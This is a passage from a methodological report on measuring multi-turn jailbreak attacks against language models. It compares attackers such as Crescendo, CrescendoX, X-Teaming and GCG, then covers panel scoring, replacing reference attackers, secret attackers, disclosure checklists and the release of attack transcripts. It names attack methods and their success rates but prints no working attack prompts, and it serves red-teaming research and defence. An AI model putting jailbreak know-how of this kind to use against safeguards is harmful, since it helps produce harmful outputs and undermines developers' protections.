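The clearest reversal is between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini is 13 points weaker than Grok under Crescendo, but Grok is 22 points weaker than Gemini under X-Teaming. This is the only one of the 28 in which both gaps are more than twice their standard error, though picking the clearest case out of so many exaggerates it a little. A single reference attacker can sort targets into broad groups, but a gap of 10 or 15 points between targets ranked next to each other may reflect the choice of attacker as much as the targets' robustness.

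The choice of attacker also determines which targets a test can distinguish. X-Teaming succeeded on one behaviour against Claude Haiku 4.5 and five against Claude Sonnet 4.5, too few to compare them. CrescendoX succeeds so often that nine targets have scores close together, between 81% and 90%. Under Crescendo, the same nine range from 50% to 79%.

### Why no formula converts one score into another

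Crescendo scores can't be converted to CrescendoX scores by adding a fixed number of points, because the difference depends on the target model. Moving from Crescendo to CrescendoX adds 13 points on Llama 3 8B and 37 on Qwen 3.5 Flash, and subtracts 6 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The drop on Claude is small enough that it could be chance, but the changes on Claude and Qwen differ by about six standard errors.

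Multiplying instead of adding doesn't help, since the ratios are 1.2, 2.3 and 0.8. Working with odds doesn't help either, although it would keep the results between 0 and 100%. The odds of success rise by a factor of 1.8 on Llama and 4.8 on Qwen, and fall by about a quarter on Claude.

A more complicated formula would also fail if it used only the Crescendo score. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 28% and 31% under Crescendo, so the formula would predict similar CrescendoX scores for both, but they score 65% and 25%. The formula would lack information about how each target reacts to the new retry rules, which a laboratory can get only by running the new attacker.

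### Four ways to report a panel

A laboratory that doesn't trust one attacker can run several and report them together. Suppose it runs $m$ attackers on $n$ behaviours, and $s_{ia}$ is 1 if attacker $a$ succeeded on behaviour $i$. It can list each attacker's rate separately, or choose one of three summaries:

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a}\mathrm{ASR}_a \qquad \text{highest}=\max_a \mathrm{ASR}_a \qquad \text{any}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_a s_{ia}$$

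The table below gives the summaries for the three attackers above, in percent. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible values because the exact value depends on how often the attackers succeeded on the same behaviours, which can't be determined from their rates alone.

| Target | Average | Highest | Broken by any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5 | 30.8 | 30.8 to 58.5 |
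| GPT-5 | 32.2 | 38.7 | 38.7 to 96.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 63.5 | 63.5 to 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 64.4 | 81.1 | 81.1 to 100 |

The average estimates the success rate of an attacker drawn at random from the panel. It is hard to interpret unless the panel's weights match how often real attackers use each method, which nobody knows. It also depends heavily on which attackers are included. With all three, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 12.7 points ahead of GPT-5. Without X-Teaming, its lead shrinks to 4.3 points. Because CrescendoX and Crescendo share the same message-writing method, that style of attack effectively makes up two-thirds of the average. Carlini and colleagues warn that applying several nearly identical attacks is less useful than adding a different one.

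Averages can also hide a total failure. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended image classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The average results looked decent, but every classifier did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. The leaderboard scores the average and the worst case separately. Both scores first divide a classifier's accuracy under each attack by the best known accuracy under that attack, so that an attack that is hard for every model doesn't dominate. A jailbreak panel could scale its scores the same way, but every target's score would then change whenever a more robust target appeared.

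The highest rate estimates what someone could achieve after learning which of the panel's attackers works best on that target. By this measure, Claude's figure comes from Crescendo and GPT-5's from CrescendoX. The comparison is fair because both targets faced the same three attackers and each figure is the highest of the three rates. But the highest of several noisy rates tends to be too high. If all three attackers had a true rate of 30% and independent errors, the highest measured rate would average about 33%.

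The share broken by at least one attacker is the closest of the four to a worst case, and Carlini and colleagues recommend its equivalent for images. They add that in practice it is often very close to the result of the single strongest attack, but this seems to be wrong for jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues found that the share broken by at least one configuration exceeded the share broken by the best single configuration by 18 to 33 percentage points. Their largest panel had 36 configurations of an attack that uses an invented code. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best configuration reached 17% and all 36 together reached 43%.

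### What a panel costs

If each attacker can make 20 target calls per behaviour, testing 21 targets on 159 behaviours takes up to 66,780 calls with one attacker and 200,340 with a panel of three. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, rejected panels as too slow, because a benchmark has to be fast if researchers are to test many models with it.

The larger budget also makes the share broken by any attacker hard to interpret. Maple and colleagues' data allow a check at equal cost. Trying all three of PAIR's instruction templates for one round each takes at most three target calls, and this succeeded on 48% of behaviours against Mistral-7B. Using only the best template for three rounds also takes at most three calls, and this reached 69%. On Qwen3-0.6B the figures were 66% and 75%. The panel's advantage disappeared in both cases once it had no extra calls. (The best template was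 known only afterwards, but on Mistral even the worst of the three reached 53%.)

The extra calls also give the judge more chances to err. If it wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, and its errors are independent, the false success rate rises from 18% with one attacker to 45% with three.

A laboratory that runs a panel should therefore publish each attacker's success rate, the share of behaviours that at least one attacker broke, and the total number of calls used to reach that share. Calculating the share takes no new runs if the software saved the outcome for every behaviour, and averaging the attackers' rates adds little. To find out whether variety helped, the laboratory can give its best single attacker all 60 calls, with restarts, and compare that attacker's success rate with the panel's share.

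Panels are also useful for checking the reference attacker. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a benchmark for image attacks that combines the results of every attack on a model into a best-known result, then scores each attack by how close it comes to that result. By the same measure, X-Teaming found at most a tenth of the behaviours known to be breakable on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Crescendo found at most 61% of those on Grok 4.1 Fast. No benchmark yet scores multi-turn jailbreaks this way, but if a reference attacker's score fell steadily, that would be a good reason to replace it.

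### A frozen tier and an adaptive tier

A panel of frozen attackers can't support a claim that a defence withstands someone who has studied it. A two-tier test compares targets and tests such claims separately. In the first tier, the laboratory runs one frozen attacker on every target and uses the results only for comparison. In the second, testers build an adaptive attack for any target whose developer claims robustness, and they report how much work they did, how many target calls they made and what they knew about the defence. Second-tier results stay out of the ranking because the attack and the effort differ between targets.

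The closest model for the two-tier option is MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that MLPerf's closed division requires everyone to use the same model as the reference implementation, so that the systems are comparable. The open division allows a different model or retraining, to encourage innovation. The analogy is limited because companies that submit results to either division want their own systems to do well, while an adaptive jailbreak test needs someone who wants the target to fail. This is a reason to give the second tier to outsiders.

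An Anthropic system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, already does something similar for prompt injection, with one part for an external benchmark and another for adaptive attackers. VentureBeat reports some of the adaptive results for Claude Opus 4.8. In a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards and 2.09% with them. For browsers, professional testers had ten tries in each of 129 environments held out from training, and the card gives success rates both per attempt and per environment. This makes the attackers' effort clear, at least in number of attempts.

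Even a perfect score in this tier has limited meaning. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, and that bound would apply only to attackers like those tested.

Results from the frozen tier can make some work in the adaptive tier unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues also ran CrescendoX against Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o with each of three published defences in place, and it succeeded on at least 79% of behaviours in every case. These results are enough to reject a claim that the defences are robust, without designing a special attack.

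The adaptive tier should also count every behaviour that the frozen attack broke, so that its result can't come out below the frozen one. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* presents an attacker that can serve in either tier, since researchers can train it once and reuse it or retrain it on each target. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed filter, the version retrained on that model succeeded on 85.0% of 40 behaviours, while a version trained only on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5%. The difference is three behaviours and could be chance, but retraining did not guarantee a better attack.

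The same researchers had also planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for this kind of testing. A two-tier scheme that includes commercial targets would need firm agreements with the providers. Without them, the adaptive tier would have the fewest results for the most widely used systems.

### Replacing the reference attacker

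A reference attacker will eventually need a successor, and MLPerf's rules on versions are a useful precedent. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between versions that MLCommons has declared compatible, and require anyone who compares results to state differences in version and division. MLCommons also keeps a log of results that it changed or withdrew after publication.

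A proposed version scheme for jailbreak attackers could be simple. Any change that can alter the messages, such as a change to the weights, instructions, memory, in-loop judge or budget, would get a new main number, such as 2.0. A new final judge that rescores saved replies would get a new minor number, such as 1.1, because the conversations are the same. Scores with different main numbers would never share a ranking.

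No formula can translate old scores into new ones, so the laboratory has to run the old and new attackers on the same targets for a while. These overlap runs, also only a proposal, would show which conclusions still hold with the new attacker and would give it a set of past results by the time it comes into use.

Zhang and colleagues' results can serve as a trial run of a version change, with Crescendo as version 1.0 and CrescendoX as 2.0. Suppose the laboratory had archived only open-weight targets, the ones it can be sure of running again. CrescendoX's attack success rate (ASR) was 12 to 30 points higher than Crescendo's on all 12 open-weight models in the comparison, so the laboratory would have wrongly concluded that the new attacker is stronger everywhere. On the nine closed models, the change ranged from −6 to +37 points. The archive would also have lacked robust targets. Under CrescendoX,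 the most robust open-weight model had an ASR of 56%, and four closed models had lower ASRs.

Overlap runs should therefore include closed models, and the laboratory has to do those runs before the providers retire the models. It should also check that every run finished. Seven of the 63 rates in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, including GPT-5's 38.7%, don't correspond to a whole number of behaviours out of 159, so those rates probably leave out a few behaviours.

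### Keeping one attacker secret

Publishing a reference attacker makes it easy for developers to train against it, which can produce very low failure rates. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal prompt-injection attacker that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6. After this training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of that attacker's direct injections. OpenAI measured this in environments held out from training, but with the same attacker the model had trained against. The figure is therefore good evidence that the training worked, but much weaker evidence that the model would resist other attackers.

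An evaluator could watch for this by also running a secret second attacker on every target and publishing its scores but not the attacker itself. The evaluator would have to compare how the two scores change over time. If one developer's new model improves far more against the public attacker than against the secret one, while other developers' models improve about equally against both, that developer probably trained on the public attacker. A gap between the two scores at a single time would not prove this. In the table at the start of this section, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a lower ASR under CrescendoX than under Crescendo, and Qwen 3.5 Flash has a far higher one, with no sign that their developers trained against either attacker.

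When the public attacker is no longer useful, evaluators could publish the secret one to replace it. The overlap runs needed to compare the two attackers' scores would already exist, and outsiders could check the secret attacker's old scores. However, a provider that hosts its own model sees every message the secret attacker sends, and could train on the conversations unless its agreement with the evaluator forbids it. For closed targets, the attacker may therefore stay secret for only one round of tests.

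## What a paper must disclose

A paper should let another laboratory rebuild the test, unless the evaluator is deliberately keeping the attacker secret. Published papers often don't. Chouldechova and colleagues found in their literature review that definitions of ASR were frequently ambiguous and that released code often left out the ASR calculation. They add that researchers usually can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless the original experiment logged its data in great detail. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

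### How much small details can matter

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on the first 100 behaviours in HarmBench, changing the setup slightly each time, and measured success rates from 71% to 85%. The differences came from settings that many papers would not mention. One was the chat template, the formatting that marks where each message begins and ends. Meta recommends one version, but the widely used Hugging Face software supplies another by default.

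| Chat template | Filter for unusable attack text | Numerical precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta | From a public version of GCG | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta | Unusual characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

With only 100 behaviours, chance could explain some of these differences. If we treat the runs as independent, the 8-point gap between the two templates is about 1.4 standard errors. The gap between 85% and 71% is about 2.4, but those are the highest and lowest of five results, so a gap that large is more likely to occur by chance than it would be between two results chosen in advance. Removing the system message lowered the rate by 30 points, or 4.6 standard errors, which is too large a drop for chance to explain.

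With the template held constant, 8-bit precision lowered the ASR by 6 points, not the 14 that Beyer and colleagues report in their paper on undocumented settings. The 14-point figure compares the 85% and 71% runs, which differed in both template and precision. Their text and table also list different filters for the 85% run.

A single token had a larger effect. Llama 2 begins each reply with a whitespace token that disappears when software converts the output to text, so reading the replies would not reveal that an attack had ignored it. An implementation of GCG that ignored this token reached 63% after 250 steps, and one that accounted for it reached 91%.

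GCG produces single messages and needs the target's weights, so a multi-turn attacker that only sends text would not make this mistake. But the target's system message, template and precision could affect any attack on it. The best evidence that details matter in conversations comes from *Jailbreak Foundry*, where access to the original code roughly doubled the success rate of one reproduced multi-turn attack.

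### The disclosure list

In the list below, a detail is essential if readers need it to tell what the ASR covers, or if a second laboratory would otherwise have to guess it and a wrong guess could change the ASR. Useful details help readers interpret or reanalyse the result.

| Part | Essential | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Exact version, system prompt, sampling settings, reply limit, active filters, dates of the test | Whether the test used an API or a chat product, if both behave alike |
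| Attacker | Exact model, full instructions, sampling settings, message limit | How often the attacker refused or lost track of the goal |
| Observation | Which replies, scores and explanations the attacker reads, and what it remembers after a retry or restart | One complete example of the attacker's input, with harmful content removed |
| State | What a retry deletes and whether a restart clears everything the target could remember | Number of accounts used |
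| Budget | Every cap, whether restarts share it, side calls, average target calls used | Attacker calls, tokens, FLOPs, money, call of first success |
| Judges | Model, instructions, scale and threshold of the in-loop and final judges, and the text each one reads | Agreement with other judges |
| Stopping rule | Conditions for ending in success and in failure | Share of attacks that ended for each reason |
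| Behaviours | Source and exact list | Results for each behaviour |
| Runs | Number planned, completed and excluded, with reasons, and number of repeats | Random seeds |
| Tuning | Targets, behaviours and judges used to develop the attacker | A log of each revision |

A paper must give the target model's fixed version as well as its name, because a provider can change the model behind a name. If the provider offers no fixed version, the paper should give the dates of the test, which are the best remaining evidence of which model answered. It must also state which filters were active, since a filter may have produced what looks like the model's own refusal. Researchers who run open weights themselves should also report the template, precision and software version. Beyer and colleagues report all three, including the version number of the software library.

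A paper needs to include the attacker's instructions in full, because a summary leaves other laboratories too much to guess. If publishing them would be dangerous, the researchers can share them privately and explain in the paper how to request access. The same description should include what the attacker observes, because feedback changes the messages it writes.

State that persists between conversations is easy to overlook because an API usually starts each conversation with an empty history. Some chat products carry information from one conversation to the next, so starting a new conversation may not fully reset the target. A provider may also restrict an account partway through a test. If the researchers then switch accounts, they may test later behaviours under different conditions from earlier ones.

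A paper should report the average number of target calls the attacker used, as well as the cap. Suppose two attackers each have a cap of 20 target calls and an ASR of 60%, but one uses four calls on average and the other uses 15. The second attacker's ASR would probably fall far more under a smaller budget, but readers couldn't tell this from the cap alone.

A description of the judge matters most when a paper compares targets or attacks. Beyer and colleagues used two common judges to score more than five million replies from ten attacks and 25 models. The gap between the two judges' attack success rates varied by attack and by model, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Readers therefore can't substitute one judge for the other, although the gap doesn't show which judge was right. A paper that compares targets should treat the judge's error rate on each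 target as an essential disclosure. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for a new attack or defence.

In one case study, Beyer and colleagues re-examined OpenAI's comparison of its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. OpenAI's paper showed the results in a chart, so they estimated the counts by measuring pixels. Under the automated judge, they got 274 safe replies for o1 and 247 for Claude, a difference with a p-value of about 0.004. With the human labels from the paper's appendix, the rates of safe replies were 92% and 90%, and the p-value was 0.38. OpenAI's researchers also had larger internal tests, and Beyer and colleagues consider their overall findings well supported. Even so, a paper should report the number of successful attacks so that readers don't have to estimate it from a chart.

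The list of behaviours matters because researchers often use only part of a test set. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and find that many papers document the selection poorly or not at all. A laboratory that picks its own 100 behaviours from HarmBench may get an easier or harder set. Publishing the identifiers takes almost no effort and lets other researchers test the same set.

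A paper must report how many runs it excluded and the rule it used to exclude them. A provider's filter may return an error message instead of a reply, and a script may log this as a technical failure. If the researchers drop those runs, they remove cases in which the defence worked, and the ASR rises. Exclusions can also be legitimate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which the judge flagged replies containing only formatting tokens as harmful, and the researchers filtered those replies out. Readers can only tell whether an exclusion was legitimate if the paper explains what it excluded.

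Repeated runs and seeds help readers separate real differences from run-to-run variation. A paper should at least give an interval for its success rate. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 58%, before allowing for randomness in the replies.

### Disclosing how the attacker was developed

Tuning deserves more space than it usually gets in papers, because it happens before the reported experiment. Chouldechova and colleagues write a jailbreaking method as a process with three inputs:

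$$\mathcal{T}:(L_0,D_0,J_0)\mapsto\mathbf{T}$$

Here $L_0$ is the system on which the researchers develop the attack, $D_0$ is the set of prompts they use, and $J_0$ is the judge they use to determine what worked. The output $\mathbf{T}$ is a set of ways to transform a harmful request. The later test has its own target $L$, prompts $D$ and judge $J$. The researchers call the attack direct when $L_0$ and $L$ are the same, and a transfer attack when they differ.

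The same notation describes a multi-turn attacker if $\mathbf{T}$ stands for its finished configuration. A paper must then name all six items and state where they overlap. If $L_0$ is one of several targets, it may look weaker than the others because the researchers fitted the attacker to it. Overlap between $D_0$ and $D$ can raise the ASR on every target because the attacker was developed on some of the test behaviours. Using the same judge for development and scoring can favour an attacker that produces replies this judge overrates.

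A paper must also disclose informal tuning. If a researcher runs the attacker on GPT-5, notices that the attacker keeps asking the same question, and rewrites its instructions before the official run, GPT-5 becomes part of $L_0$. This is a sensible way to fix a fault, and a short log of such changes would be enough to disclose it.

### A record for one published result

MT-JailBench documents its attacks better than most papers, so it is a fair test of the list. The record below covers one result, Crescendo against GPT-5 with the smaller budget. Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 24.8% with the attack's own judge and 18.3% when all three judges had to agree.

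| Field | Given in the paper | Missing from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Target version and dates | GPT-5 | Dated version, reasoning setting for this run, dates |
| Target's system prompt and settings | Nothing specific | System prompt, sampling settings, reply limit |
| Filters | A warning that providers' safeguards may affect results | Which filters were active |
| Attacker model | Qwen2.5-32B | Precision, sampling settings for this run |
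| Attacker's instructions | An outline | Full text |
| What the attacker observes | Conversation history and the target's replies | Whether it sees the judge's score or its own retried messages |
| Budget caps | 5 turns, 10 target calls, 3 retries per turn | Nothing |
| Actual use | Nothing | Average target calls |
| State | No restarts | What remains in memory after a retry |
| In-loop judge | GPT-4o with the full text of a five-point scale, and a retry after a score of 1 | GPT-4o version, sampling settings, score that counts as success |
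| Final judge | The same scale for 24.8%, or three sets of instructions for 18.3% | GPT-4o version, error rates on GPT-5's replies |
| Stopping rule | Success or an exhausted limit | Share of attacks that ended each way |
| Behaviours | A standard subset of 159 from HarmBench | Identifiers |
| Excluded runs | Nothing | Number and reasons |
| Repeats and seeds | Nothing | Both |
| Tuning | Nothing | Whether the researchers adjusted the attacker on any of the targets |

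Zhang and colleagues also released their code, which may supply some of these missing details, especially the attacker's instructions and default settings. But code can change after publication, so a paper should identify the exact version that produced its results. Readers also can't tell from the code which version of GPT-5 the researchers tested unless they recorded it.

Excluded runs affect the reported success rates, but their number is missing. With 159 behaviours, 39 successes give 24.5% and 40 give 25.2%, so no whole number of successes gives 24.8%. If the rates under both judging rules cover the same runs, the largest total that fits 24.8% and 18.3% is 153 behaviours, with 38 and 28 successes. For X-Teaming against GPT-5, the rates of 31.8% and 25.2% give a total of 151 by the same calculation. This suggests that six behaviours are missing from the first result and eight from the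 second.

Under each attack's own judge, Crescendo's success rate is 23.9% if every missing behaviour counts as a failure and 27.7% if every one counts as a success. For X-Teaming, the range is 30.2% to 35.2%. The ranges don't overlap, so X-Teaming stays ahead, but the same omission could easily reverse a closer comparison. One sentence about failed runs would have made this calculation unnecessary.

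A second record, for Conley and Chang's multi-turn tests at Cisco, leaves the fields for attacker model, turn limit and judge blank. GPT-5.4 had an ASR of 24.7% in those tests, almost exactly the rate for GPT-5 in MT-JailBench. Without the missing details, a reader can't tell from these two numbers whether OpenAI's models became more robust.

A developer that publishes a system card could fill in the target fields more easily than outside researchers, because it knows the model's exact weights, system prompt and filters. Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, which report success rates per attempt and per environment, are a useful precedent for the budget field. A system card that reports a multi-turn jailbreak rate could similarly give success rates per target call and per behaviour, and also disclose the attacker model, its instructions and both judges.

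### How the list compares with published guidance

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, offers the shortest practical standard. It records each attack result with its target model, judge, access assumptions and attempt budget. When a study leaves out these details, the survey keeps only a narrower, qualitative claim. It does not treat a high ASR as stronger evidence if the budget or judge is unclear. A paper that omits these details can therefore have its main number left out of later reviews.

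Those four fields suit a survey that covers many kinds of attack, but a multi-turn test also needs to disclose the attacker model, because replacing one 7B attacker with another reversed the order of two targets under PAIR. Ulurmak and Kurban also want researchers to choose attempt budgets in advance and lock the model versions under test. Rankings can change with the budget, so a researcher who sees the whole curve first could pick the most flattering point. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

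Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, choose estimands that support the comparison they want to make, check that the test prompts call for undesirable behaviour, and report the judge's performance separately for each target and attack. These recommendations mainly concern what an ASR means, so a paper could follow them all and still omit a temperature or a memory rule that another laboratory needs.

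Beyer and colleagues cover more of the technical side, asking researchers to document precision, tokenization and chat templates, to compare attacks at the same effort or the same success rate, and to use several judges with some manual checking. In their 2019 checklist for image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues likewise ask for a precise threat model, released code and the full settings of each attack. The checklist predates attackers that hold a conversation, so it has no items equivalent to retries or an attacker's memory.

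Official guidance covers related evaluations, but not what a multi-turn jailbreak paper must disclose. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The draft is about automated benchmarks, with sections on choosing them, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. NIST said it expected to write further voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

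A second document is *Best Practice* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, completed in July. It is the network's first best-practice guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It builds on AI 800-2 and still linked to the draft version. It advises outside evaluators on automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and explicitly excludes red-team testing (adversarial attempts to find weaknesses), even when automated.

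Two of its ideas transfer well to jailbreak tests. The document separates the scoring of outputs, which should always be the same for every model, from the conditions that produce them, which may differ if the aim is to find the most a model can do. Jailbreak tests can likewise use a reference attacker or an adaptive one, with the final judge fixed in both cases. The document also recommends that evaluators who refine a test repeatedly record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A tuning log for an attacker needs the same three entries.

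A footnote in the document points to a stricter requirement in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which model evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer would struggle to show that a multi-turn test is reproducible without disclosing most of the essential fields.

NIST issued two more drafts in November 2026. NIST (2026) proposes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with terms for an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge that papers could use in the observation and tuning fields. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI ("SI" is NIST's abbreviation for super intelligence). Comments close on December 18 for the first draft and on February 22, 2027 for the second. None of these official documents is specifically about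 automated multi-turn attackers, so for now conferences and journals are better placed to require a record. Beyer and colleagues want organisers to write mandatory guidelines for each subfield and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them.

### Publishing the conversations

A paper should also release its transcripts, because even a complete record describes only the rules of a test. Transcripts show what happened, and let other researchers apply a better judge, look for attacker drift and check the count of target calls. They matter most for commercial targets, because nobody can repeat the conversations once the provider retires the model. They are also small enough to store easily. A full test of one target, with 159 behaviours, 20 calls per behaviour and 600 tokens per exchange, produces about 1.9 million tokens, or less than 10 megabytes of ordinary English text.

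The obstacle is that a successful transcript contains both a working attack and the harmful answer. Publishing it could help someone misuse the model, and could also let a developer train against the attacker. Researchers have three main options:

| Option | What other researchers can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Rescore every reply and examine every message | Anyone can copy the attacks and harmful answers |
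| Gated access | The same, after approval | Someone has to vet applicants and maintain the archive |
| Hashes and summary logs | Recalculate rates and check that a file has not changed | Nobody can rescore replies without the transcripts |

Releasing full transcripts openly makes a study easiest to reproduce, and is reasonable when the behaviours are harmless stand-ins, such as writing the word "purple". For seriously harmful behaviours, researchers could remove the dangerous parts of the replies first. A new judge could not then assess the passages that matter most, so redacted transcripts are more useful for studying the attacker than for checking the attack success rate (ASR).

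Gated access keeps nearly all the scientific value for approved researchers, but everyone else must trust the people with access. The laboratory that ran the test should not be the only one to decide who gets access, because it has an interest in who checks its work. An independent archive could make those decisions and keep the files if the laboratory closes.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, but the hash does not reveal the contents. A laboratory can publish hashes of its transcripts with its paper and later give the transcripts to an auditor, who can confirm that they are the same files. The laboratory should hash whole transcripts with a secret random string added, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and check the guess by computing its hash.

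Hashes cannot prove that a transcript is genuine or that the laboratory included every run. The summary log therefore needs a row for every planned attack, including those that crashed. Each row can list the behaviour ID, both judges' verdicts, the number of turns and target calls, the call at which the attack first succeeded, and the reason it ended. Readers could then recalculate the ASR at smaller budgets, run a paired test between two targets, or find missing behaviours without working backwards from rounded percentages.

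The benefit of restricting transcripts also depends on what else the laboratory has released. If the attacker has open weights and its instructions are public, anyone can run it on an open-weight target and generate similar conversations, so restricting the transcripts protects little. If the instructions are private, the transcripts need the same restriction, because the attacker's messages would reveal much of its method.

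For most tests of seriously harmful behaviours, the best combination is a public summary log, public hashes and gated transcripts. The log and hashes take almost no effort to produce, as long as the software saves the data during the test.
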